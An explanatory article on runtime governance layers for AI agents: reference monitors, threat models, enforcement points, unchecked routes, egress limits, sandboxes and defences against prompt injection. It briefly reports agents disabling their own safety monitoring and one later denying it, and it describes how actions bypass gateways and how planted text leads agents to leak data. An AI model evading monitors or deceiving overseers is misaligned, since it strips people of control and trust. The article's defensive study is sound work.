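# Attacks on the runtime governance layer of an AI pipeline, and the defences against them

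## What a runtime governance layer does and who might attack it

A governed AI pipeline is an AI system whose inputs, actions and outputs pass through checks set by an organisation's policy. The runtime governance layer is the software that applies those checks while the system runs. It can allow, block or change an action, send it to a person for a decision, and record what happened. Organisations need such layers because language models now work as agents, which read files, send messages and change records on somebody's behalf. Logging is only part of governance, because recording a forbidden action does not stop it. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls observability descriptive and governance prescriptive.

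The model doesn't access files or mail servers directly. A program around it, the harness, passes it information and carries out the actions it requests. To request an action, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to databases, file systems and outside services. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, a developer post from April 2026, points out that the protocol has no built-in check on whether this agent may use this tool, with these arguments, at this time. Microsoft's engineers also tested the simpler alternative of writing the rules into the model's instructions and relying on it to follow them. On 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, the policy violation rate was 26.67%. The test was small, and Microsoft ran it to introduce its own product, but it supports the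 modest conclusion that instructions to a model are not a security boundary.

The Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source runtime governance layer that Microsoft (2026) released as seven packages. Teams can install the packages separately, so two firms that run the toolkit may have quite different layers.

### One action from request to record

Suppose a firm assigns an AI agent to one legal matter. The agent may read one client's folder and email documents from it to outside counsel, the independent lawyers the firm hired for the case. It doesn't need to open any other folder or email anyone else. For documents marked confidential, the firm's policy also requires a staff member to approve the email before the agent sends it.

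An employee asks the agent to send counsel the signed contract. The employee is the principal, which is the person, service or agent on whose authority an action takes place. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the source of much of this vocabulary, describes the principal as the unit of accountability in a computer system. The model forms a plan (find the contract, read it, attach it, send it) and issues tool calls one after another. Each call arrives at an enforcement point, where the layer intercepts the action and compares it with policy. An enforcement point on the network between the harness and its tools is called a gateway.

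The layer can make this comparison for the email in two ways. A deterministic check is a rule that ordinary code evaluates, always giving the same answer for the same input. It can check whether the recipient's address is counsel's and whether the attachment comes from the client's folder. A guard model is an AI model used to judge whether an input, output or action breaks policy. It helps where no simple rule will do, such as when checking whether the covering note reveals something about another client. If the contract is confidential, the layer holds the call and shows it to a reviewer. Once the reviewer approves, the harness sends the message, and the layer may also inspect the mail server's reply. The layer then writes an audit record of who asked, under what authority, what was sent and which rules applied.

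Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, identifies seven points along much the same path, from forming the plan to sealing the record. One component, the "reasoning plane", makes every decision, and the organisation's existing network, identity, endpoint and data controls (the other four planes) carry it out. In Tallam's worked example, an agent fetches a quarterly report to summarise it. The layer approves the plan and limits the search to documents the user may read. It then removes the agent's permission to write outside the company for the rest of the session, and rewrites the request so that personal details arrive as stand-in tokens. The last two steps, both triggered by a harmless retrieval, are interventions that a plain "allow" or "deny" could not express. The example is a design on paper, and Tallam acknowledges that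 the moment just before execution is the only one of the seven points that every current harness exposes, and that few expose the plan.

A firm can run a check on every call only if the check is fast enough. In a reference implementation with a simulated agent, Tallam found that rule decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, while an agent's action takes 100 milliseconds or more. A guard model has to generate a full response for each decision, and *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) argues that this limits such models to conversational turns. Developers seem to be using them more widely already. *Tether* (2026), which covers agents that work at the command line, states that many production harnesses already have a second model review proposed commands before they run.

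### The reference monitor

The design descends from work on shared computers in the early 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the report of a panel that the US Air Force convened to plan research on how people with different security clearances could use the same machine. Defences around the machine could not solve this problem, because the panel's attacker was a malicious user who was allowed to log in and run programs. The panel preferred to check, inside the machine, every reference that a program makes to data, a device or another program. A mechanism compares each reference with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson calls this concept a reference monitor and pictures the list as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells.

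Any mechanism that implements the concept has to meet three requirements:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other requirements.
- It must be tamperproof. Once an attacker can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works in all cases, and nobody has a basis for certifying the system.

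A commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, met none of these requirements. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that restriction suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times. More testing could not solve the problem for a mechanism of that size. In Anderson's view, a team that tries to break in and fails has established only that the security state of the system is unknown.

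Designers of agent layers now claim that their monitors are always invoked, tamperproof and small enough to verify, but these claims rest heavily on assumptions about deployment. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a monitor that is the sole MCP proxy between model and tools, runs in its own process, and applies four layers of deterministic rules. It is always invoked, provided that the firm has left no other route to the tools. *Kairos* (2026) objects that a monitor at this level sees only the actions an agent declares, and places its own monitor at the input and output of the host machine instead. It assumes that this monitor is small and tamperproof. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* concedes that its monitor is only partly tamperproof, and that the part simple enough to verify is a pattern matcher that a determined attacker could evade.

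Verification has made firmer progress. The policy engine in *Tether* comes with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and the verified policy compiles directly into the running monitor. *Agenra* (2026) has a Lean core that checks each call against the state of the task and uses up quotas and approvals before the tool runs. The proofs cover only the core, so *Agenra* still relies on the ordinary code that carries calls to it and on the human reviewers. The monitor can establish that an approval exists, but not that the reviewer judged correctly.

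Microsoft likens its toolkit to an operating-system kernel for agents. The toolkit has a similar role but offers weaker protection. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes it as application-layer middleware that provides no kernel or hardware isolation. The processor helps a kernel keep other programs out of its memory, but it doesn't protect a library from other code running in the same application.

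Three years after the Air Force study, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in the lecture slides *Principles*. Complete mediation applies "always invoked" to the whole system, so every access to every object must be checked for authority, even during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Stored decisions are therefore suspect. If the firm takes counsel off the case at noon, a layer that stored the morning's "allow" will keep sending documents. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the rights the job needs. This limits the damage when something else fails, since an agent that can open only one folder cannot leak the contents of another, even if someone misleads it.

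Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless it has been explicitly permitted, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If the firm keeps a list of permitted recipients and leaves out counsel's second address, the layer blocks an email and somebody complains the same day. If the firm instead keeps a list of forbidden recipients and leaves one out, documents go to that recipient and nobody notices. The same caution applies when a check crashes or times out. A layer that fails closed then blocks the action, while one that fails open lets it through.

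Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend separation of privilege, where a mechanism needs two keys held by different people. Requiring a human to approve an agent's action is a version of that idea.

### The attackers

The Air Force panel concentrated on one attacker. An agent's layer has at least seven, and they differ mainly in what they can reach.

A malicious user, or a thief with a user's login, may ask the agent for a folder that the user isn't allowed to open, as the employee does in the panel's original case. Someone who writes content that the agent reads doesn't need an account. Anyone whose document ends up in the client's folder can plant text in it that the system treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. A compromised tool may return false results or do more than its stated function. Where several agents work together, one may exercise more authority than anyone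 meant to give it. An insider misuses genuine authority, like an administrator who quietly adds a private address to the list of permitted recipients.

Tallam's adversary model covers these five attackers. Tallam assumes that they can plant content, manipulate what tools return, and try to replay or forge credentials, but cannot forge a signature without the key or alter a sealed record without detection. Much of the security therefore depends on who holds the keys.

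The governed agent itself is also a possible attacker. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness for tool-using agents, treats the host application and the enforcement code as trusted, but not tool outputs, plugin descriptions or the model's own plans. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks, and that one of them later denied it. Treating the agent as a possible attacker is broadly consistent with the classical model, in which the reference monitor was always meant to contain programs already running inside the machine.

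The operator, who installs, configures and runs the layer, differs from other possible attackers because a reference monitor enforces what an external authority has authorised, and here the operator is that authority.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the time of use, including output filters, sandboxes, rate limits and signed tool calls. It considers attackers in four roles: the developer of a model, the deployer who runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it. In each role, the attacker may have low, medium or high resources, where high means a state. Against a user, 13 of the 20 mechanisms are adequate at low resources, 6 at medium and 3 at high. Against a deployer, the figures are 9, 2 and 0. When the deployer has high resources, 17 mechanisms are inadequate and the other three offer partial protection.

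Ansari explains that nearly all the mechanisms depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the platform. A deployer with its own servers is not subject to the platform's filters and quotas. The two mechanisms that remain adequate against a medium-resource deployer both rely on cryptography: signatures on tool calls, and hardware-backed proof of what software is running.

The ratings are one researcher's judgements from vendors' documentation and the literature. A second rater re-scored a sample of seven mechanisms, and only for technical readiness. The exact counts therefore deserve little weight, but the reasoning also applies to a single firm. No rule inside the layer can stop an administrator who can switch the layer off. The firm can, however, give other people control of something the administrator lacks, such as a signing key, a copy of the log or a second approval.

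### Two published threat models

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* starts from four trust boundaries, the places where information or authority crosses from one party to another. Prompts, approvals, policies and configuration cross from humans to the agent. Credentials and delegated work cross between agents. Actions cross from the agent to its tools, and Microsoft rates this boundary the riskiest because a bypass there can lead directly to data theft or destruction. The last boundary separates the agent from the platform's control plane: package registries, release systems, audit systems and deployment targets.

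Microsoft then applies STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of its six categories:

- Spoofing, as when a hostile agent impersonates a trusted one.
- Tampering with policies, audit logs or software.
- Repudiation, in which a user or agent denies having taken a high-risk action.
- Information disclosure, such as the leak of a secret through a tool or a message.
- Denial of service, which here includes runaway agents and expensive loops.
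- Elevation of privilege, where an agent acts outside its intended scope.

Tallam sorts threats by where they arise in the agent's work, and arrives at seven:

- Indirect prompt injection: text in retrieved material manipulates the agent's plan.
- Tool chain abuse: actions that policy permits one by one add up to something it forbids.
- Connector overreach: a connection to a data source opens far more than the task needs, such as a whole mailbox for the sake of one thread.
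- Approval evasion: the agent brings about an effect that needs approval by way of an action the approval rule does not name.
- Delegation chain exploitation: an agent uses authority that should have shrunk on its way down a chain of delegations.
- Audit opacity: nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the agent did and on whose authority.
- Workflow integrity loss: permitted changes to records gradually turn a business process into one that nobody authorised.

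The two models overlap on planted instructions, excess authority and poor records. Tallam's model is better on attacks that unfold over a sequence of actions. STRIDE has a category for leaks of a client's secrets, but it doesn't direct an analyst to look for a leak made up of steps that are each allowed, and Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit does not correlate sequences of allowed actions. Microsoft's model covers availability and the software supply chain better. Tallam puts denial of service out of scope, which is a serious gap for a design that fails closed, because anyone who can stall the check can stop the firm's work.

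Both say less about attacks on the layer itself. Tallam places the reasoning plane inside the trust boundary, acknowledges that its compromise would be catastrophic, and relies on detection. Because the plane's decisions are deterministic, an auditor can rerun them from the record and find any that do not match, as long as the record's integrity is protected by something the reasoning plane does not control. Microsoft covers altered policies and logs, and lists over-permissive policies and hurried human approvers among the remaining risks. Neither model includes a hostile operator.

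The threats are easier to organize by the part of the layer they target, because each part has its own property that an attack can break.

| Part of the layer | Property an attack breaks | Kind of defence that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement point | Complete mediation: every action passes a check | Confinement that leaves the agent no other route to tools and data |
| Rules on actions | Coverage of combined effects, whatever the agent has read | Limits on what the agent may do after it reads untrusted or confidential material |
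| Guard model | Sound judgement, delivered in time | Deterministic checks on serious actions; failing closed |
| Policy files, settings and software | Integrity: the layer runs the rules the firm approved | Signed and reviewed changes, denial by default, tests of what the layer actually enforces |
| Identities and delegation | Authenticity and attenuation (authority can shrink as it passes from one party to another, but never grow) | Signed, short-lived credentials; rights bounded by those of every earlier party in the chain |
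| Human approval | Agreement between what the reviewer saw and what the harness carries out | Effect binding, which ties an approval to the exact action and arguments |
| Audit record | Completeness and integrity | A hash chain, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, with the latest fingerprint held outside the layer |

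## Actions that never reach the check

A control can check only the actions that pass through its enforcement point. Suppose the firm that sends contracts to outside counsel checks every email at a gateway in front of its mail server. The agent can also run short scripts, and one script opens its own network connection and uploads the contract somewhere else. The gateway doesn't apply its rule about recipients to the upload, even if the rule is flawless, and its log has no entry for the upload. This is a failure of complete mediation whether an attacker's text prompted the script or the agent used it for convenience.

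A gate outside the agent therefore depends on the system around it. The gate in *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) holds an agent's actions until somebody decides whether to allow them, and its guarantees apply only if every side effect goes through it. Khan enforces this condition for network traffic in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files, start other programs or use the network. Files, shared memory and other local channels need separate controls.

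### Four places to put the check

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) classifies runtime controls by position and finds that the position that covers the most actions also reveals the least about each one.

A gateway receives the full content of every tool call that passes through it, including the arguments, and can inspect the reply. Millstone (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describes a gateway that narrows a query before it reaches the database, then removes records or masks values in the response. But many harnesses start some of their tools as local programs and exchange messages with them directly, so those calls never reach the gateway. The gateway also misses files that the harness writes and connections that a script opens.

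The harness's own permission system decides whether a tool call may go ahead, sometimes by asking the user. It has access to the tool's name, the arguments and the session history, and it covers both local and remote tools because the harness sends both kinds of call. It cannot observe what a tool does once it starts running. If an agent writes a script and runs it later, the permission system checks the request to run it, but not the actions the script then takes.

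Like the permission system, a policy engine inside the harness process runs just before the harness sends out a call. It evaluates written rules that can set precise limits on an argument, but it misses the same actions as the permission system. In the design that Toyoda and colleagues describe, the engine receives the argument values without the tool's name or the session.

A control in the kernel can cover the files, processes and connections of everything the agent starts, however indirectly, but the information it gets is crude. When the agent emails counsel, for example, it can detect that a program connected to the mail server, but not who received the email or which tool call caused the connection. It also has to separate the agent's activity from that of unrelated programs on the same machine.

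Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured how much indirect actions matter, using 38 rules from 15 software projects, such as a rule to run the tests before saving a new version of the code. For each rule, an agent produced two compliant sequences of work and three violations, one by an ordinary tool call and two indirect. The researchers' kernel control, ActPlane, detected 77% of the 114 violations, while three controls at the level of tool calls (a language model, pattern matching and an information-flow tracker) detected 34 to 40%. The mix of cases favours a kernel control, because two thirds of the violations were indirect and all four systems performed comparably on the direct ones. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, somewhat fewer than the other three, which interfered with 24 to 28. It slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% with 32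 rules loaded, and a heavier software build by up to 8.4%.

### Coverage against the kernel's record

To find out which actions a deployed control evaluates at all, Toyoda and colleagues first listed the paths by which a harness can cause an effect. They found 15. Some run through tools inside the harness or processes it starts. Others are network connections, or calls to remote, local and nested tool servers. The rest include work the harness hands to another agent or a scheduler, and exchanges that are not tool calls, such as a request from a tool server back to the harness. They compiled the list in discussion with two AI models, and it may not be complete.

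For each of eight deployment designs, they then derived what should happen on every path. A control checks a path that crosses its enforcement point. A path counts as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it. On some paths the outcome depends on how the firm connects its systems. Their matrix gives these totals:

| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on setup | Unchecked |
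|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway for remote tools, default-deny network | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for remote and local tools, default-deny network | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel control | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

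A plain gateway checks one path, the tool call to a remote server. Five paths escape every design below the kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool's code performs directly inside the harness
- traffic through a local intermediary
- jobs for a scheduler
- background processes that outlive the call that started them
- requests from tool servers back into the harness

Adding a gateway to harness permissions doesn't help with any of these paths. The first path's boundary is somewhat unclear, because the paper's example is a coding agent's built-in file-editing tools, and a harness can ordinarily ask for permission before running them.

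To test the derivation, the researchers ran 15 fixed actions on a deployment of each design. Their software replayed the actions through a real harness without a language model, so every design faced the same ones. Before each run, the software issued an action that the policy had to deny, and it continued only after the control had refused that action and logged the refusal. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine, and the researchers checked the control's own log against that record.

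Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened direct network connections or accessed credentials. Harness permissions and Microsoft's gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

ActPlane, the kernel control in the test, also checked seven of the 15 actions, with almost no overlap between the two sets. It missed every tool call and one network message of a type it does not monitor. A kernel control could in principle check all four paths in the test, so ActPlane checked far fewer actions than its position allows. Such a control covers only the operations to which its developers have attached it. This result is compatible with the 77% that Zheng and colleagues report, because they counted violations of rules written for the test, while Toyoda and colleagues counted whether each action reached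 any check.

An action counts as checked if it crosses an enforcement point, even if the rule there is wrong and lets a harmful action through. The study did not measure how well any control stops attacks, and the kernel run contains only one denial. The 15 actions tested represent only four of the 15 paths. Of the five paths that escape every design below the kernel, the test included only direct operations inside the harness, and the case for the other four escaping paths rests on analysis. The kernel's record does not name the tool behind an operation, so the researchers had to match events to actions by other means.

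Still, the main result is hard to dispute because it follows from where the controls are placed. It also matters in practice, because gateways were the largest group among the deployed systems the researchers classified, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level control they found to test.

### Closing the unchecked routes

A firm can route more actions through a check or make the unchecked routes useless. Default-deny network egress does the second, using rules outside the agent's control to drop every outbound connection except those to a short list of destinations. When Toyoda and colleagues added such rules to a plain gateway, both direct network actions in their test failed.

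*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, by Podala Narasimha (2026), describes how to set this up on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The agent may contact only the gateway, the model provider and the service that looks up network names. The list of allowed destinations has to use names, because the numerical addresses of outside services change. The built-in network rules in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service cannot filter by name, so firms using that service need extra software.

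*Silent Egress* (2026) compares a list of permitted domains with instructions to the model. In its test, a web page contained text planted to make an agent send out a secret. The list blocked every attempt. With a warning in the model's instructions and markers around the untrusted text instead, the secret still leaked in 57% of runs. The test used one small model and 30 runs per condition, and the attacker's domain was plainly outside the list. A list cannot stop a leak through a domain it permits, and it always has to permit the model provider's domain.

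Lists of forbidden items are much weaker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a test of 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

Routing local tools through the gateway raises its coverage from one path to three. The firm places the local tool servers behind the gateway, so the harness no longer exchanges messages with them directly. The gateway can then apply one set of rules to local and remote tools. It still cannot monitor what a tool does once it is running.

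The firm can also keep credentials away from the agent. If only the gateway holds the password for a service, an action that goes around the gateway arrives without one, and the service refuses it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials, which has the same effect. Nobody can trick the agent into revealing a credential it never has. Millstone adds that an agent with an employee's credential can open everything the employee could, but lacks the employee's normal habits and can sweep through every record within reach. Withholding credentials protects only services that ask for them, not a file on the agent's own disk.

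A sandbox deals with that file by limiting what a program can reach, without judging what the program does. The usual kind is a container, which shares its host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel or the container software may let a program escape. Rashidi cites one such flaw, since repaired, in a common container runtime. For code written by an agent, Podala Narasimha recommends stronger isolation with either gVisor or Kata Containers. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the host, while Kata Containers gives each workload its own small virtual machine. The sandbox should hold no credentials and last for one session. Direct file operations then stay inside it, and background processes end when it does, even though no check has examined either.

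These restrictions make agents less successful and more expensive to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 programming tasks, first without restrictions and then with a list of permitted network destinations, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. Every process that the agent started inherited the limits. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0 to 167.3%. A combination built on xAI's Grok 4.5 had both the smallest fall in success and the largest rise in cost.

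Seven of the tasks had no solution within the restrictions, which could account for up to 8 points of the loss. Poor error messages may account for another part, because the agents didn't know about the restrictions until something failed. Zheng and colleagues found that agents complied after 98% of detected violations when ActPlane gave a reason for the refusal, compared with 31% when they got a generic error. Firms may therefore recover some of the loss by telling agents why they were blocked.

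For the actions that remain, Toyoda and colleagues recommend pairing a control in the harness with one in the kernel. The harness supplies the meaning of a tool call, and the kernel covers what happens after the tool starts. The researchers did not test the pair together, but in separate runs the two kinds of control covered 14 of the 15 test actions between them, all except the network message that ActPlane does not monitor.

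### One decision or several

A firm with several enforcement points has to choose whether each makes its own decisions. Tallam's five-plane architecture leaves every decision to the reasoning plane, which has the agent's plan, the chain of people and agents that gave the agent its authority, and the session history. Each of the other controls receives its own instruction and reports whether it succeeded.

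Tallam objects to separate decisions because each control has only part of the context. The identity system can identify the calling agent, but not the whole chain of delegation behind it. The data control can identify the requested document, but not what the agent plans to do with it. An agent could read a confidential file, summarise it and email the summary to an outsider, and each control could approve the step it checks. Some rules also depend on what the agent did earlier. A firm may want to stop an agent that has opened one customer's records from opening another's in the same session, but a control that checks each request in isolation cannot apply that rule.

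Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes framework calls for independent decisions at several points, because any one of them may be wrong. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. In one example, a planted line in a log leads an agent to try to shut down a company's checkout service by reducing the number of running copies to zero. The gateway's policy forbids this. If the gateway is misconfigured and lets the request through, the Kubernetes API server has its own rule against the same action. The gateway can decide earlier and with more context than the API server, but an agent with a stolen credential might bypass it. Every change to the system must still go through the API server.

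Duplicate rules are hard to keep consistent, as the framework's own example shows. In the printed sample, the API server's rule applies only to requests from the agents' accounts, but in the full architecture the tool servers make the requests from their own accounts. Although the framework's list of components extends the rule to those accounts, a firm that copied only the sample would have no second check in the case the example describes. Podala Narasimha lists this kind of policy drift among the remaining risks.

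Both designs use several enforcement points, and Tallam's controls can still stop an action if their own constraints conflict with their instructions. The difference matters most when the central reasoning plane mistakenly allows an action, because the other controls will then help to carry it out unless their own settings forbid it. Tallam's design also lets low-stakes actions go ahead before the slower controls have finished, and reverses them if one of those controls fails, but this doesn't help with an email that has already been sent.

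A sensible compromise would be to use one central check for decisions that need context, and separate controls for a few absolute prohibitions. The storage system can enforce a rule such as "never delete the client archive" on its own, without knowing the agent's plan. The separate controls should be administered by different people from those who run the central check, because a second check adds little if the same mistake or administrator can defeat both.

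Neither side can yet support its case with evidence from attacks on a working system. Tallam tested the decision engine with a simulated agent and simulated controls. Podala Narasimha reports no measured attack rates, and the framework's table of which layers stop which threats is the author's own assessment. Rashidi found the same gap more widely, with none of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control comparing the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Podala Narasimha proposes a useful experiment that switches off the upper layers to see whether each lower one still prevents the harm by itself.

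## Planted instructions and harmful sequences of permitted actions

An action can pass every enforcement point and still be one that should be blocked. The firm's agent routinely emails documents, so an email that serves an attacker may look much like one that serves the employee. Text the agent reads can change what it tries to do.

### Why the cure for SQL injection fails for language

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a carelessly written program pastes a visitor's input straight into a command, the database runs any SQL in that input. Parameterised queries solved this problem. The program sends a command with gaps in it, and the database fixes the command's structure before any input goes in. The database then treats the input only as a value, such as a name to search for.

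*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places both attacks in a wider family that exploits a confusion of data with commands. Engineers brought the older attacks in this family under control by separating data from commands, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input.

A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the text of the contract as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruitment software that scores CVs. A candidate can hide an instruction in the CV, and the model may follow it.

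English grammar doesn't mark which reader a command is meant for. "Please forward this to the finance team" may be an order to the agent, or part of an email that an employee asked it to summarise. Developers can put markers around outside text or train the model to ignore instructions in it. These measures make attacks harder, but neither enforces the separation between commands and data that a parameterised query does.

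In a post, David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. David C advises assuming that models will sometimes be tricked this way, and using deterministic checks to limit what they can then do.

### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Suppose the employee asks the agent to email the signed contract to counsel and to ask a courier by email to collect the paper original. The agent is allowed to read the contract and to email the courier. But if it copies the contract's terms into the courier's email, confidential information leaves the firm through two permitted actions. Planted text could cause this, or the agent could include too much detail on its own.

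Many policy engines miss such a leak because they are stateless, meaning they keep no record of earlier requests. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) compares two versions of one engine on 500 requests, each valid by itself. The stateless version approved all 500. The version that kept a history let only 2 run without intervention and began refusing requests at the eleventh. The stateless version was certain to approve every request, and a burst of requests is easier to detect than a leak spread over two different tools. But the comparison isolates the effect of keeping a history, because both versions used the same scoring and thresholds.

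### Rules on tool names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent to the tool calls its task requires. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. For the firm's task, the rules might let the agent read files only in the client's folder and send email only to counsel and the courier. If planted text leads the agent to email a stranger, Progent blocks the call and returns an explanation, and the agent can carry on with the legitimate work.

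Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them from the employee's request before the agent reads any outside text. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates, such as narrowing "any file in the folder" to the one file that turned out to be the contract. Because these updates draw on text that an attacker may have written, Progent compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any update that would allow an additional call needs approval, so planted text that misleads the model cannot silently widen the agent's permissions.

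Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. Its attacks are placed in the material that the agent's tools return. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small re-test on a much weaker model and also found a large reduction.

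The headline figures don't measure the guarantee about widening authority, because they come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. Much of the protection came from the initial rules, which reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. Only 6% of proposed updates were expansions. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion.

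Progent would not stop the leak to the courier, because the rules allow both the tool and the recipient. The firm could forbid attachments in that message, but a pattern cannot reliably match contract terms written in ordinary prose. An attack can also stay within the task's permissions. A planted document might lead the agent to send counsel an outdated draft from the right folder, and every argument in the tool call would satisfy the rules. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope.

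### Rules about the session

A session-state rule forbids a combination of actions. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), every session has a confidentiality level that can rise but never fall. When an agent queries a database of confidential records, the session becomes confidential. The layer then blocks any upload the agent attempts to an outside cloud service, whatever the upload contains.

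The firm could adopt a similar rule that lets the agent email only counsel once it has opened the contract. The courier could then never receive the contract's terms, but the agent also couldn't send the courier even a harmless collection request after opening the contract.

The layer has to keep the session's history where the agent cannot change it. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) stores the history in the enforcement layer and does not base deterministic decisions on the agent's account of where information came from. It also records sensitive values as they appear. If a contact list returns a phone number, the layer can detect that number in a later email, even when a different agent sends it.

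*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, goes further by including the permitted order of actions in the policy. A model drafts the policy using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy is a pattern for valid sequences of tool calls, based on regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text. For the firm, it could require the agent to write to the courier, then read the contract, then write to counsel. The agent completes both jobs, and it has no contract terms to disclose when it writes to the courier.

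A Sapien policy can also tie an argument to an earlier result. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A plain list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to any account. Sapien makes the agent look up the transactions first, then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed in the results.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attack. This is a stricter test than counting the attacks that fool a particular model. The policies ruled out 93 to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62 to 85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. Agents restricted by the policies completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted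 agents. Long tasks remain difficult to confine, since a hijacked agent could still carry out at least 15% of the Toolathlon attacks. A vague request also produces a broad policy, which Sapien does not try to correct.

### Labels that follow data

A session-wide rule treats every message after the confidential read as suspect. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels individual pieces of data and carries those labels forward as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which gives each piece of data one label recording whether it is trusted and another listing who may read it.

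When the agent derives a result z from two inputs x and y, the labels combine as follows:

- trust(z) = the lower of trust(x) and trust(y)
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read the first document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read the second, only Bob and Carol may read the summary.

FIDES checks these labels before a tool call. Its trust rule allows an action with real consequences only if the action is based on trusted information. This resembles Biba's 1977 integrity model for conventional computers. Its confidentiality rule allows a message to go only to people entitled to read everything in it.

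The trust rule severely limits an ordinary agent. As soon as the agent reads an untrusted document, its whole conversation becomes untrusted, and it can no longer send email. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the agent needs a summary, a separate model with no access to tools writes one and stores it in another variable. The planning model can also send this isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and the one-bit answer gives an attacker very little room to plant an instruction.

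In the firm's task, the planner can find the contract from a trusted list of file names, attach the variable that holds it without opening it, and address the email to counsel. Text planted in the contract then never reaches the planner. If the planner does open the variable, its context becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks an email to a stranger.

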